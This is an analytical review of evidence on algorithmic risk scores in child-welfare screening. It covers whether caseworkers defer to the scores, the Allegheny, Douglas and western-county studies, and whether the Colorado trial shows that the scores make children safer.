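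Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Current practice falls short of this standard. Allegheny held open meetings before the launch and invited more than 30 groups, including the ACLU and the courts, but it had no evidence that screeners could tell a good score from a bad one. The 2026 federal grants asked applicants to describe how staff could override a score, which is much easier than showing that oversight works.

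Green's criticism is strongest against overrides, reviews and the instruction to use clinical judgment, and has less force against limits that don't rely on vigilance. An investigator who never sees the score doesn't have to resist it, and a rule that a score alone can trigger only an offer of help holds even if everyone believes the score. So a cautious agency should rely mainly on rules about who sees the score and what it can trigger, and treat human judgment as a backup.

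The other reply concerns *Loomis*. A sentencing score bears on the final decision, so it's fair to ask what it adds. A screening score can be useful by changing where staff look. In the invented family's case, it led a supervisor to an old report, which she could then assess for herself. The score can therefore matter even though the decision rests on other facts, as long as those facts are enough to support it. That defense works for rereading a file but gets weaker with each step towards removing a child.

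Allegheny's own account still gives some support to Green's worry about false reassurance. The county answers critics by pointing to its staff's freedom to override the tool. But in 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said its defaults, which it called "nudges," had only minimally increased agreement with the model, and it was considering a stronger approach. The county can't rely on overrides to catch the model's mistakes while trying to reduce them, unless it knows which overrides were right.

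## Do caseworkers defer to the score?

Allegheny County tells critics that staff can override the tool, but that protects families only if staff can tell when the tool is wrong. The studies described here examine only how staff respond to scores during screening, in Allegheny County, Douglas County and an unnamed large county in the western United States. Staff did not simply follow the score in any of the three, and in Douglas County they rarely changed their minds because of it. There is some evidence, though, that a mistaken flag can lead staff to investigate a family they would otherwise have left alone.

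### Why agreement proves little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call omission and commission. A screener makes an error of omission by missing a child in danger because the score was low, and an error of commission by opening an investigation because the score was high, although the call and the file gave good reasons not to.

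Counting how often staff agree with the score doesn't measure either error, because staff and the model draw on many of the same records. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to Allegheny's data in a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They calculated scores for reports that the county received before it launched the tool in August 2016, when no screener could have seen a score. The correlation between the score and the share of reports that staff investigated was 0.90 before the launch and 0.98 after it. Both figures are high partly because they compare averages at each of the 20 scores rather than individual decisions, but the first can't be a result of deference.

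The high-risk flag raises the same problem. Staff investigated 65 percent of the reports that would have qualified for a flag before the launch, and 77 percent afterwards. The net change was only 12 reports in every 100, so the second figure alone could exaggerate how often staff defer to the tool. The tool may also have improved some of those decisions by drawing attention to a history that a busy screener had missed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who evaluated a later version of the tool, listed screening in a larger share of higher-risk children among its goals. The same rise can therefore be a success or a sign of automation bias, depending on whether the families needed a visit.

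To detect automation bias, researchers need reports where the score was wrong and staff had information that contradicted it, along with similar reports without a wrong score for comparison. It would be unethical to show screeners false scores about real children on purpose, but Allegheny's software showed them some by accident.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny

Until February 2019, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zero when the true value was higher, so a parent with three earlier reports could be counted as having none. Most of the scores shown to screeners were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

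De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months, comparing the score staff saw with the correct score. Among reports showing a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the families whose scores were too low went on to receive services after an investigation, against 15 percent of the others. Staff were also somewhat less likely to follow a mistaken flag, investigating 57 percent of the reports flagged by mistake and 66 percent of all flagged reports.

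The researchers took this as evidence that people can correct a machine's errors. That may be right, but a screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because she would have heard the caller, read the true records and investigated the more worrying families, including those whose scores were too low. Staff changed their decisions after the launch, so they weren't ignoring the tool altogether, but nothing in the data shows that anyone noticed a particular score was wrong. The errors also weren't random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of a family's score error from its other records, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that the true score doesn't capture.

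Another weakness of comparing mistaken flags with correct ones is that families with a mistaken flag had lower true scores, so staff would probably have investigated fewer of them without any flag. Deference would show up as a difference between families with a mistaken flag and similar families with no flag. The follow-up paper makes this comparison and finds that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for reports with a mistaken flag as for similar reports with no flag. Those investigations were also less likely to lead to services, as one would expect if the flag had sent investigators to families who didn't need them.

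Only 41 reports carried a mistaken flag, so this is weak evidence of automation bias. The p-value was 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set but below the more common 0.05. The earlier, more reassuring result is no stronger, because the gap between 66 and 57 percent amounts to about four families if it came from a similar number of reports.

The researchers found strong evidence that staff avoided errors of omission. Staff went on investigating high-risk families even when the screen showed a score more than 12 points too low. But the county had no low-risk protocol at the time, so screeners could disregard a falsely low score without asking anyone. Since November 2018, such a score has been able to make screening out the default.

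### Newer and more experienced staff

Screeners who learned the job before the tool was introduced might be better at working without it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 28,736 Allegheny reports handled by 76 screeners from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven were senior staff, who had screened at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Sixteen were junior staff, who started after the launch, and the other 49 were temporary or occasional screeners.

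Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners, after adjusting for the allegations, the family's characteristics and the supervisor. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, the rise is about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Junior screeners investigated fewer families overall. They were about ten percentage points less likely than senior screeners to investigate a family that scored 1, but only about four percentage points less likely to investigate a family that scored 20.

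Junior staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior staff, which may mean they rely on it more, but the difference has other possible explanations. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, and the score may not capture that complexity. The study also measured only how closely decisions followed the score, not whether the decisions were good. Junior staff were no worse than senior staff at dealing with the faulty scores.

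Allegheny screeners at every level of experience were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, so their review protected children more than it protected families. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit, or may find scores that are too high harder to spot.

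The finding on experience could matter more with time. Senior staff handled 41 percent of the reports in the study, and there must be fewer of them now, because nobody hired after August 2016 has screened reports in Allegheny without the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to find ways to preserve what experienced staff know.

### What Allegheny's staff said

Interviews help explain why staff follow or disregard a score. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the county's screening office twice and showed 12 screeners and supervisors ideas for redesigning the tool. Staff liked ideas that would help them understand the score, add what they knew about the family, or send feedback, but were much less comfortable with displays that compared a family to similar past cases or showed how uncertain the prediction was. Some of the people who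 use the score thus object, as parents do, to judging one family by what happened to others.

The paper also summarizes a companion study of the same office, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Staff there felt they had received little training or information on how the model works. The model was designed to predict removal, which did not match what they were trying to decide, and they felt pressure from the organization over how much to rely on the tool.

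Pressure to follow the score makes the figures on agreement harder to interpret. A supervisor may approve an investigation because she trusts the score, or because she expects a manager to question her if she doesn't. Only the first is automation bias, but both appear in the data as agreement. Training staff to question the model would not address the second.

When staff disregarded a score, they often did so because it relied on old history. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who said a ten-year-old prison record "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The paper also credits workers' decisions with reducing the racial gaps that the tool alone would have produced.

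### How often supervisors override the flag

The most direct measure of compliance is how often supervisors accept the default. Three analyses of Allegheny's original high-risk rule give similar rates, including the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

| Source | Period | Flagged reports investigated | Flagged reports overridden |
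|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | 66 percent | 34 percent |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 63 percent | 37 percent |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | 61 percent | 39 percent |

The analyses cover overlapping periods and exclude different reports, so the small differences between them do not show a trend. Supervisors overrode more than a third of flags, even when the screen labeled them "mandatory", so they were not approving flags automatically.

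The default's effect on decisions is harder to determine, but it may be small. Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for a flag, according to the data that De-Arteaga and colleagues used. They would therefore have investigated most of the same families without the default, which they follow 61 to 66 percent of the time. The two groups of reports aren't identical, because the fault hid the flag on many that should have carried it. A small effect is consistent with the county's own conclusion in 2019 that its defaults had barely increased agreement with the model.

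All three rates come from the tool's first version, before the county revised the high-risk protocol and added a low-risk one. The county's human services department wrote in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors override both defaults "regularly". It would have to follow up with the families to learn whether supervisors override the defaults in the right cases.

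### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

The Allegheny studies are early findings from one county, and most of them infer staff members' thinking from their decisions. In January 2026, Eiermann and colleagues published a study of screening teams' conversations in Douglas County. During its trial, the county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and let researchers film their meetings. The usable recordings cover 41 meetings and 207 reports. On average, teams spent 12 minutes on a report, including less than three minutes deliberating before they reached a first view.

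High scores changed two decisions. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that they couldn't rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. The score was 20, and a caseworker said she wasn't comfortable with that plan, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that saw the score, so the score changed more than 1 in 100 of those teams' decisions, but the rate was still low.

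In both cases, the score seems to have prompted the team to revisit a doubt it already had. This is close to what supporters of scores hope for, and neither team cited the score as proof of danger.

When other scores matched a team's decision, the team noted them and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Caseworkers found middling scores useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted a team's decision, the team usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to old reports or that the model couldn't know about a recent divorce or a new stepparent. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the concerns behind the score.

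Some of these explanations were sound, since the model doesn't use the current allegation. Others were guesses. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but Douglas County's model doesn't include criminal records. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. Overriding a score for a mistaken reason, even if the decision turns out to be right, is not the human oversight that agencies describe when they defend these tools.

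The researchers also found no statistically significant association between higher scores and more investigations, but with so few reports, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link as strong as the one in Allegheny. The transcripts are also limited because they come from the first months of the tool's use and staff knew that researchers were filming them. Nor can they show whether a matching score made a team more confident in a bad decision. If a team wrongly screens out a report and then sees a score of 2, the score changes nobody's mind, but someone who had doubts may stop voicing them.

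Both changes in Douglas County were from screening out to investigating. Eiermann and colleagues cite the wider trial, in which staff who saw the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families, and suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly. If so, a tool can still add investigations even when staff mostly ignore it.

### Mornings with the score and afternoons without

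Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a much larger set of decisions in the unnamed western county. Vaithianathan led the team that developed Allegheny's tool, so she has an interest in the result. In December 2021 the county began showing a score to its morning screening teams, but a technical limit kept afternoon teams from seeing it. The data contain about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, one for each child on each report, but the main comparisons use far fewer.

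Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to send more of them to a gentler assessment that ends without a formal finding. They found no effect on higher-risk families. The effects were modest and faded after the early months, even though teams were opening the score more often. Staff may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have started looking at it without changing their decisions.

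The design is weaker than it first appears. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same, so the unadjusted gap is in the opposite direction from the conclusion. The sessions also handled somewhat different reports. The best remedy would be to compare mornings and afternoons before the launch, but the time records were too unreliable.

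The results also depend on the statistical model. In the main analysis, with every adjustment, teams using the tool were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate a low-risk report. In an appendix analysis with more than three times as many records, the drop was about 4 points, which could be due to chance. That analysis also suggests that investigations of high-risk families rose by about 5 points, which contradicts the main conclusion. The safest conclusion is that the score had no large effect in either direction.

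The score appears in a color that ranges from green to red, and no rule tells teams what to do at any color. To isolate the effect of the color, the researchers compared families just below and just above each color change, whose estimated risk was nearly the same. Teams investigated more families and opened more formal investigations just above the change from orange to red. The other changes made no difference, except for an effect in the opposite direction between the two lowest categories. Because the researchers tested several boundaries, one or two such results could be chance. If the effect at red is real, where designers set the threshold for red can determine whether a family is investigated.

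### Seeing a number and facing a default

Staff can freely ignore a score, but a supervisor who rejects Allegheny's high-risk protocol has to justify the decision in writing. Even a supervisor who distrusts the model may let the protocol's default stand at the end of a long day. Evidence that staff can disregard a score is therefore only weak evidence that they can resist a default.

Staff can feel pressure to follow a score even when no rule ties it to an action. In Douglas County, which had no such rule, one team worried that the score might lead a supervisor to overturn its decision to screen out a report. If supervisors routinely questioned decisions that went against high scores, staff would soon follow the score by default.

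The studies don't separate the effect of the number from that of the default well. Douglas County and the western county used only a number, and its influence was small. Allegheny used both, and investigations of the highest-risk families rose by 12 or 13 percentage points. The default may not explain that rise, because Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated these families at the same rate whether or not the fault had hidden the flag. Most of the families without a flag still had fairly high scores on the screen, so the number alone may have been enough to prompt investigations. The launch may also have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. However, the default may have pushed staff into needless investigations among the 41 mistaken flags.

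Allegheny could use its own records to separate the effects. When it widened the low-risk protocol in October 2019, the screen for a nine-year-old with a score of 12, for example, began to show a recommendation instead of a number. If staff investigated a sharply lower share of such reports starting that month, the default probably caused the drop, and the county could then look at what happened to the children.

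Whether caseworkers defer to the score matters because agencies tend to respond to weak effects by pushing staff harder to follow it. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a tool either changes little or needs a rule to enforce it. They suggest that agencies consider investigating every report with a high or very high score by default, unless the team explains in writing why not. They think automation bias is less of a worry in their county because a team discusses every report. But the evidence that staff think for themselves comes mostly from places where the score was optional or the default was weak, so it can't show that a stronger default would be safe.

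### Decisions that nobody has tested

None of these studies tested whether staff catch errors under Allegheny's low-risk protocol, such as a low score for a family whose records are in another state. The screener still hears the allegation, which helped during the fault, but it is unclear whether she would act on it as readily if that meant going against the recommendation.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the decision to remove a child. Every study here is about people who read a report in an office, have the family's records in front of them and can pass a doubtful case to an investigator. A caseworker deciding on an emergency removal has seen the home, which should make her rely less on a score. But she may have only minutes to decide, and nobody will check the facts before the child leaves. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research, mostly from aviation and medicine, in which time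 pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. The same literature suggests that having to answer for a decision reduces that reliance. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these pressures on removal decisions.

Haim and Vaithianathan report removals, but we can't tell from their figures whether caseworkers defer to the score. Within 75 days of a report, 0.36 percent of children whose team had used the tool were in care (about 16 of 4,424), compared with 0.13 percent of the others (about 10 of 7,819). Teams chose when to open the score, so they may have opened it for the more worrying families, and nothing indicates that the caseworkers who later removed the children had seen it.

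The Northampton County trial comes closer to answering this question, because supervisors there saw scores after an investigation had begun. But the rise in foster care placements it found, like a rise in investigations, could mean either that supervisors used good information well or that they deferred to the score. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which scores were wrong and whether supervisors had evidence that should have made them doubt those scores.

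## Do scores make children safer?

Removals and confirmed findings are the agency's own decisions, so testing whether scores make children safer requires a measure that caseworkers don't control. Grimon and Mills used hospital records in their Colorado experiment, which provides the best evidence so far that showing screeners a risk score protects children. When screening teams could see a family's score, the children later had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in a comparison group. Teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

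### How the Colorado trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone first reported a family, software randomly assigned the family to a treatment or comparison group. Screening teams could open the children's scores after hearing the allegation, but only for families in the treatment group. Families stayed in their group if someone reported them again, so with few exceptions the teams never saw a score for a comparison family.

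Grimon and Mills analyzed 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. They excluded about a third of the children whom the software had scored for the first time, mostly because their reports never reached a regular screening team or a relative was already in the trial. Teams could ignore the tool, but they noted a score for at least 73 percent of the children whose scores were available. The main results compare all children whose scores were available to teams with all children whose scores were not, whether or not a team looked, so they measure the effect of giving teams access.

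Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool, calculated the scores and ran the random assignment. Grimon, at Stockholm University, and Mills, at the University of Notre Dame, describe themselves as independent of the developers, though the trial is part of the developers' research program. Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing paid for it. The hospital data came from the state's hospital association, which has no obvious stake in the tool.

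The random assignment went wrong twice. Until March 2021, the developers' software overwrote some children's assignments, and the researchers dropped the 238 children affected. The developers' correction moved 80 comparison children into the group with scores. It also assigned siblings separately if the records listed no mother, and showed the family's scores if any sibling was assigned to the group with scores. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the comparison group. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings in these families. They also compared the two groups on 25 characteristics, including earlier hospital visits, and found no sign of imbalance.

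### Turning hospital visits into a measure of harm

Doctors seldom record maltreatment as a diagnosis. In the comparison group there was about one such visit for every 100 children. Grimon and Mills therefore counted six kinds of visit that earlier research links to abuse or neglect, and combined them into a "harm index". For each kind of visit they calculated:

z = (the child's visits − the comparison group's average) / the comparison group's standard deviation

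The standard deviation measures how much children vary around the average. The harm index is the average of a child's six z-scores, rescaled so that the comparison group averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each kind of visit has equal weight, so a visit for an assault, which is rare, raises the index much more than an ordinary emergency visit. A single visit can also count more than once. If a toddler swallows a parent's pills and goes to the emergency room, the visit counts as both high priority and substance exposure.

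The researchers excluded the first 30 days after a report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem. The index is still an indirect measure, since many injuries are accidents and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit.

### What happened to the children

The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the score made no difference, was 0.046. All six kinds of visit were less common in that group, but none of the six differences had a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold.

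| Kind of visit | Visits per 100 children without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit, such as some asthma attacks | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Recorded maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

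Grimon and Mills report 90 percent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones. Their interval for the drop in the harm index runs from 0.009 to 0.091, and a 95 percent interval calculated from the same figures would run from 0.001 to 0.099. Their estimate of 21 percent fewer injury visits has a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 39 percent fewer, and a 95 percent interval would run from 42 percent fewer to 2 percent more.

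Before the analysis, the researchers had registered which kinds of visit to count, but not how to combine them. They disclosed this and tried other methods. Three gave p-values of about 0.05. The simplest, which counts each relevant visit once, gave a 13 percent drop with a p-value of 0.10. The result doesn't depend on one formula, but its statistical significance is borderline under most of them.

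Much of the gain may come from a small number of children. The share of children in the top 1 percent of the harm index fell from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent, or about 20 children by Grimon and Mills's estimate. An average drop of 0.05 standard deviations across the roughly 2,600 children in the group with scores adds up to about 130 standard deviations. Twenty fewer children at six or seven standard deviations above the average would account for all of it, and children in the top group ranged from 2.6 to 29 above the average. When the researchers counted whether a child had each kind of visit rather than how many, the drop shrank to 0.038 and could be due to chance. Protecting the 20 children in the most danger would be valuable, but an estimate that depends on so few cases is fragile.

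The researchers also looked for signs that something other than safety had changed. Total hospital use and low-priority visits stayed about the same, so parents probably weren't just avoiding hospitals. For 11 percent of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to open the score and couldn't, and these children fared no better than the comparison group. This would be expected if the score caused the improvement, but the sample was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the main result.

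The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, plus $15,000 a year afterwards. Using a low estimate of $62,500 in public costs per maltreated child, Grimon and Mills calculate that sparing 20 children saved $1.25 million. This assumes that the 20 would otherwise have become victims for the first time, but Grimon and Mills acknowledge that many may already have suffered abuse or neglect.

### How the teams may have chosen better

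Teams investigated about 30 percent of families in both groups, and the rate was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool, so a focus on high-scoring families doesn't explain the result. An earlier draft of the paper reported that teams with the tool were slightly less likely to investigate high scorers. Grimon and Mills dropped that finding after realizing it came from 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow team with no access to scores.

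There are good reasons for such a flat pattern. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. The law doesn't allow an investigation when the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, even if the family has a long file. Caseworkers had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

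If the score helped, it must have helped teams choose between families with similar scores. The best evidence for this is that children whom teams screened out later suffered less harm when the team had the score (0.06 standard deviations, p ≈ 0.07). No investigator visited after these reports, so the difference suggests that teams with scores were better at recognizing which children were safe. When teams did send an investigator, the investigator found an injury in about 11 percent of cases with the tool and 6 percent without it. Investigators weren't supposed to see the score, though they could have found it in the team's notes.

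Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Teams with the tool were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, such as reports where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the Douglas County recordings, in which a score sometimes led a team to revisit a doubt.

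For the explanation to hold, investigations would have to help children a lot. Suppose the score led teams to redirect a third of their investigations, so that 10 percent of all the children got a visit they wouldn't have had otherwise. To lower the average harm by 0.05, each of those visits would have to lower a child's index by 0.5, even if the families who lost a visit were no worse off. By comparison, the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't was 0.46. A benefit that large is possible if a few of the visits reached children in extreme danger, but the trial can't show what the investigators did for them.

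### If the score alone had decided

Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals in their western county better than the screening teams' decisions did. Because of the legal limits on investigations, the Colorado trial couldn't include a group in which decisions followed the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in such a group.

The researchers considered a rule that would investigate the 30 percent of comparison children with the highest risk scores, the same share that the teams investigated. In a group of 1,000 children, the teams and the rule would each investigate 300. Because the teams' choices barely followed the score, only about 90 children would be investigated by both, roughly the number expected by chance. The counts here and below are illustrative, but the assumptions are the researchers'.

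| | Score would investigate | Score would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | 90 children. Use the harm that occurred. | 210 children. Assume that none would have been worse off without the visit. |
| **Team screened out** | 210 children. Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred. | 490 children. Use the harm that occurred. |

Nobody knows how much a team's visit benefits a child, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values, each the same for every child. They didn't let a child's harm fall below the level for no hospital visits, since an investigation can't prevent hospital visits that wouldn't have happened. The assumptions are deliberately favorable to the score, since under them cancelling 210 of the teams' visits harms no child, while adding 210 new visits brings a benefit.

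Even so, a rule based on the score alone did not do better than teams that could see the score. For any benefit below one standard deviation, about twice the foster care gap, average harm was lower with the teams than under the rule, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For larger benefits, average harm was about equal. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

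A real rule would probably have done worse than this best case for the score, because some of the canceled visits must have protected someone. That is a sound reason not to let this score replace a team. But the paper's abstract says that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is a stronger claim than a statistical tie can support.

Part of the result is also built into the method. If 210 children in 1,000 get a new visit and each visit lowers harm by 0.1, average harm can fall by only 0.02, less than half the drop in the trial. With an effect that small, no ranking of the children, however accurate, could match the teams. Grimon and Mills also tested a rule with perfect foresight, which investigates the children who would later suffer the most harm. It beat the teams only if a visit lowered harm by more than 0.5.

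The assumption that everyone benefits equally fits poorly with the trial's results. A benefit of 0.5 takes a child from 10 standard deviations above the average to 9.5, but the trial's gains seem to come largely from children who left the extreme range altogether. If some visits help that much, the exercise may underestimate the benefit of a rule that sends investigators to more of the children in grave danger. The exercise is weaker evidence against a better model, such as one that predicts injuries as well as removals.

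### If a high score had forced an investigation

An agency could also keep the teams but require an investigation above a certain score, a stricter version of Allegheny's high-risk protocol. To estimate what this rule would add, Grimon and Mills looked at the children it would affect, those with high scores whom teams had screened out.

Among screened-out children with a score of 20, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above with it. Without the tool, investigating every child who scored 20 might have prevented some serious harm. Teams with the tool did not investigate a larger share of these children, but the ones they screened out were much safer. Grimon and Mills conclude that once teams could see the score, forcing investigations would have added little and put more families through a visit.

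This analysis uses a child's later harm as a guide to what a visit could have prevented, which may overstate or understate the benefit of visits. A visit might do nothing for a teenager who harms himself, or might help a child who never goes to a hospital. The analysis also leaves out what staff would stop doing to make time for the extra visits.

The numbers are also small. The difference of 0.46 between the two groups at a score of 20 has a p-value of 0.07, and a 90 percent interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.88. If the true difference is near the bottom of that range, teams with the tool missed many children whom a rule would have caught. Even so, the finding is the most direct evidence against Haim and Vaithianathan's suggestion that agencies consider investigating high scorers by default. It applies best to counties like this one, where a team of about five people discusses each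 report.

### How far one trial can go

Random assignment rules out most other explanations. Countywide changes, such as the pandemic or a new policy, can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the same teams reviewed both groups' reports in the same months. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that access to this score reduced some kinds of hospital visit in this county. The county's investigation rate stayed the same, so more frequent investigation doesn't explain the reduction either.

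The size of the benefit is much less certain. When a trial is only just large enough to detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too high, because lower ones don't reach significance. Grimon and Mills put the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 85 percent for the harm index. But they calculated this partly from the difference they had observed, and for a significance threshold of 0.10, so it is weak evidence that the trial was large enough. A second trial could estimate the benefit more reliably if its researchers fixed the index in advance.

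The trial also cannot show that the tool would work elsewhere. The county is 92 percent white, its median income is about 15 percent above the national figure, and it investigates a below-average, though not unusual, share of reports. Its model does not use the current allegation, and that omission may have reminded teams that judging the call was their job. An agency where one screener makes the decision, with a default already set, would be testing a different system.

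In the trial, giving teams access to the score made no detectable difference to how many children entered foster care, but the trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change. There was also no clear change in later reports to the hotline. Reports from the police, which the researchers consider more reliable, fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The hospital records stop in June 2022, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasted.

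### The trial that the pandemic disrupted

Douglas County's trial of another tool from Vaithianathan's research center might have provided the second test. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it and found that team discussions were slightly shorter and that teams investigated a somewhat different mix of families. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial was too small, partly because of the pandemic, to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

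Its design also made later outcomes harder to interpret, because the county randomly assigned teams on particular days, rather than families, to see the score. A family reported three times could come before a team without the score in March and teams with it in June and September. Any later injury would be hard to attribute to either condition, and families with many reports were the most likely to have their score seen at least once. The lack of a measured benefit in Douglas County is therefore not evidence that the tool failed.

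In the unnamed western county, two comparisons of later reports gave opposite results. In one, Haim and Vaithianathan found that children were about three percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the tool. In the other, which covers only the period after the launch, 56 percent of the children whose teams used the tool were reported again, compared with 51 percent of the rest. Neither comparison adjusts for differences between the families, and teams chose when to open the score. Stanford Law School paid for part of the study.

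### Before and after in Allegheny County

Allegheny County never ran a randomized trial of its tool. Instead, it hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to compare reports from before and after the launch. They didn't build the tool, but they worked for the agency that had chosen it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the county paid for both the tool and the evaluation with public money and grants from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, Casey Family Programs and a pool of local foundations. Two peer reviewers commented on drafts of the first evaluation, and the department acknowledges that the evaluation's design was less robust than a randomized trial.

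In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

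By this measure, decisions to investigate became more accurate, though part of the gain faded. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. When the county launched the tool, it stopped requiring a short visit before screening out reports on that age group, so the evaluators can't tell whether the tool or the change in visits caused any decline. The measure is also weak evidence about safety, since "further action" is the agency's own decision, and a child whom nobody reports again may be safe or may have gone unnoticed.

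The second evaluation followed children for six months. It compared the period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021, by which time the county had its wider low-risk protocol. Reports of abuse, which Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate, served as a comparison because the tool played no part in them. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, later reports became less common for children in the general protective cases and more common for those in the abuse cases. Removals after an investigation fell significantly in the general protective cases and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount in the abuse cases.

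This looks like a benefit, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the number of later reports did not fall for the highest-risk group, which the tool is mainly meant to help. Second, about a year of the later period came after the pandemic began. School closures probably reduced reports of truancy and neglect more than reports of serious abuse, so the abuse cases may not show what would have happened without the tool. The evaluators adjusted for the month and many features of each case, but they couldn't observe 2020 without the pandemic.

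### Tools used during investigations

Models that flag cases after an investigation has opened have a weaker record. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. Eiermann, then at Duke University, had not developed the tools himself. The most common was Eckerd's Rapid Safety Feedback, which Illinois had abandoned. This tool estimates the chance that an agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. When the estimate is above 50 percent, the caseworker commonly reviews the case more closely and a supervisor reviews it separately.

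Agencies confirmed maltreatment in about 1 percent fewer cases overall after adopting the tools. Confirmations rose among high-risk children and fell among relatively low-risk children. The tools are meant partly to prevent further abuse and neglect, but they did not make later confirmations less likely. Eiermann also found that the effects differed by county, which is another reason not to generalize from one trial.

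The study is large, but it can't establish whether children were safer. Confirming maltreatment depends on a caseworker's judgment, and closer reviews could uncover more of it even if less occurred. Matching also can't account for everything else that changed when an agency bought a tool, often after a scandal or under new leadership. Still, the results don't support the idea that flags during investigations prevent harm. The Colorado trial didn't test that idea because its investigators did not have the score.

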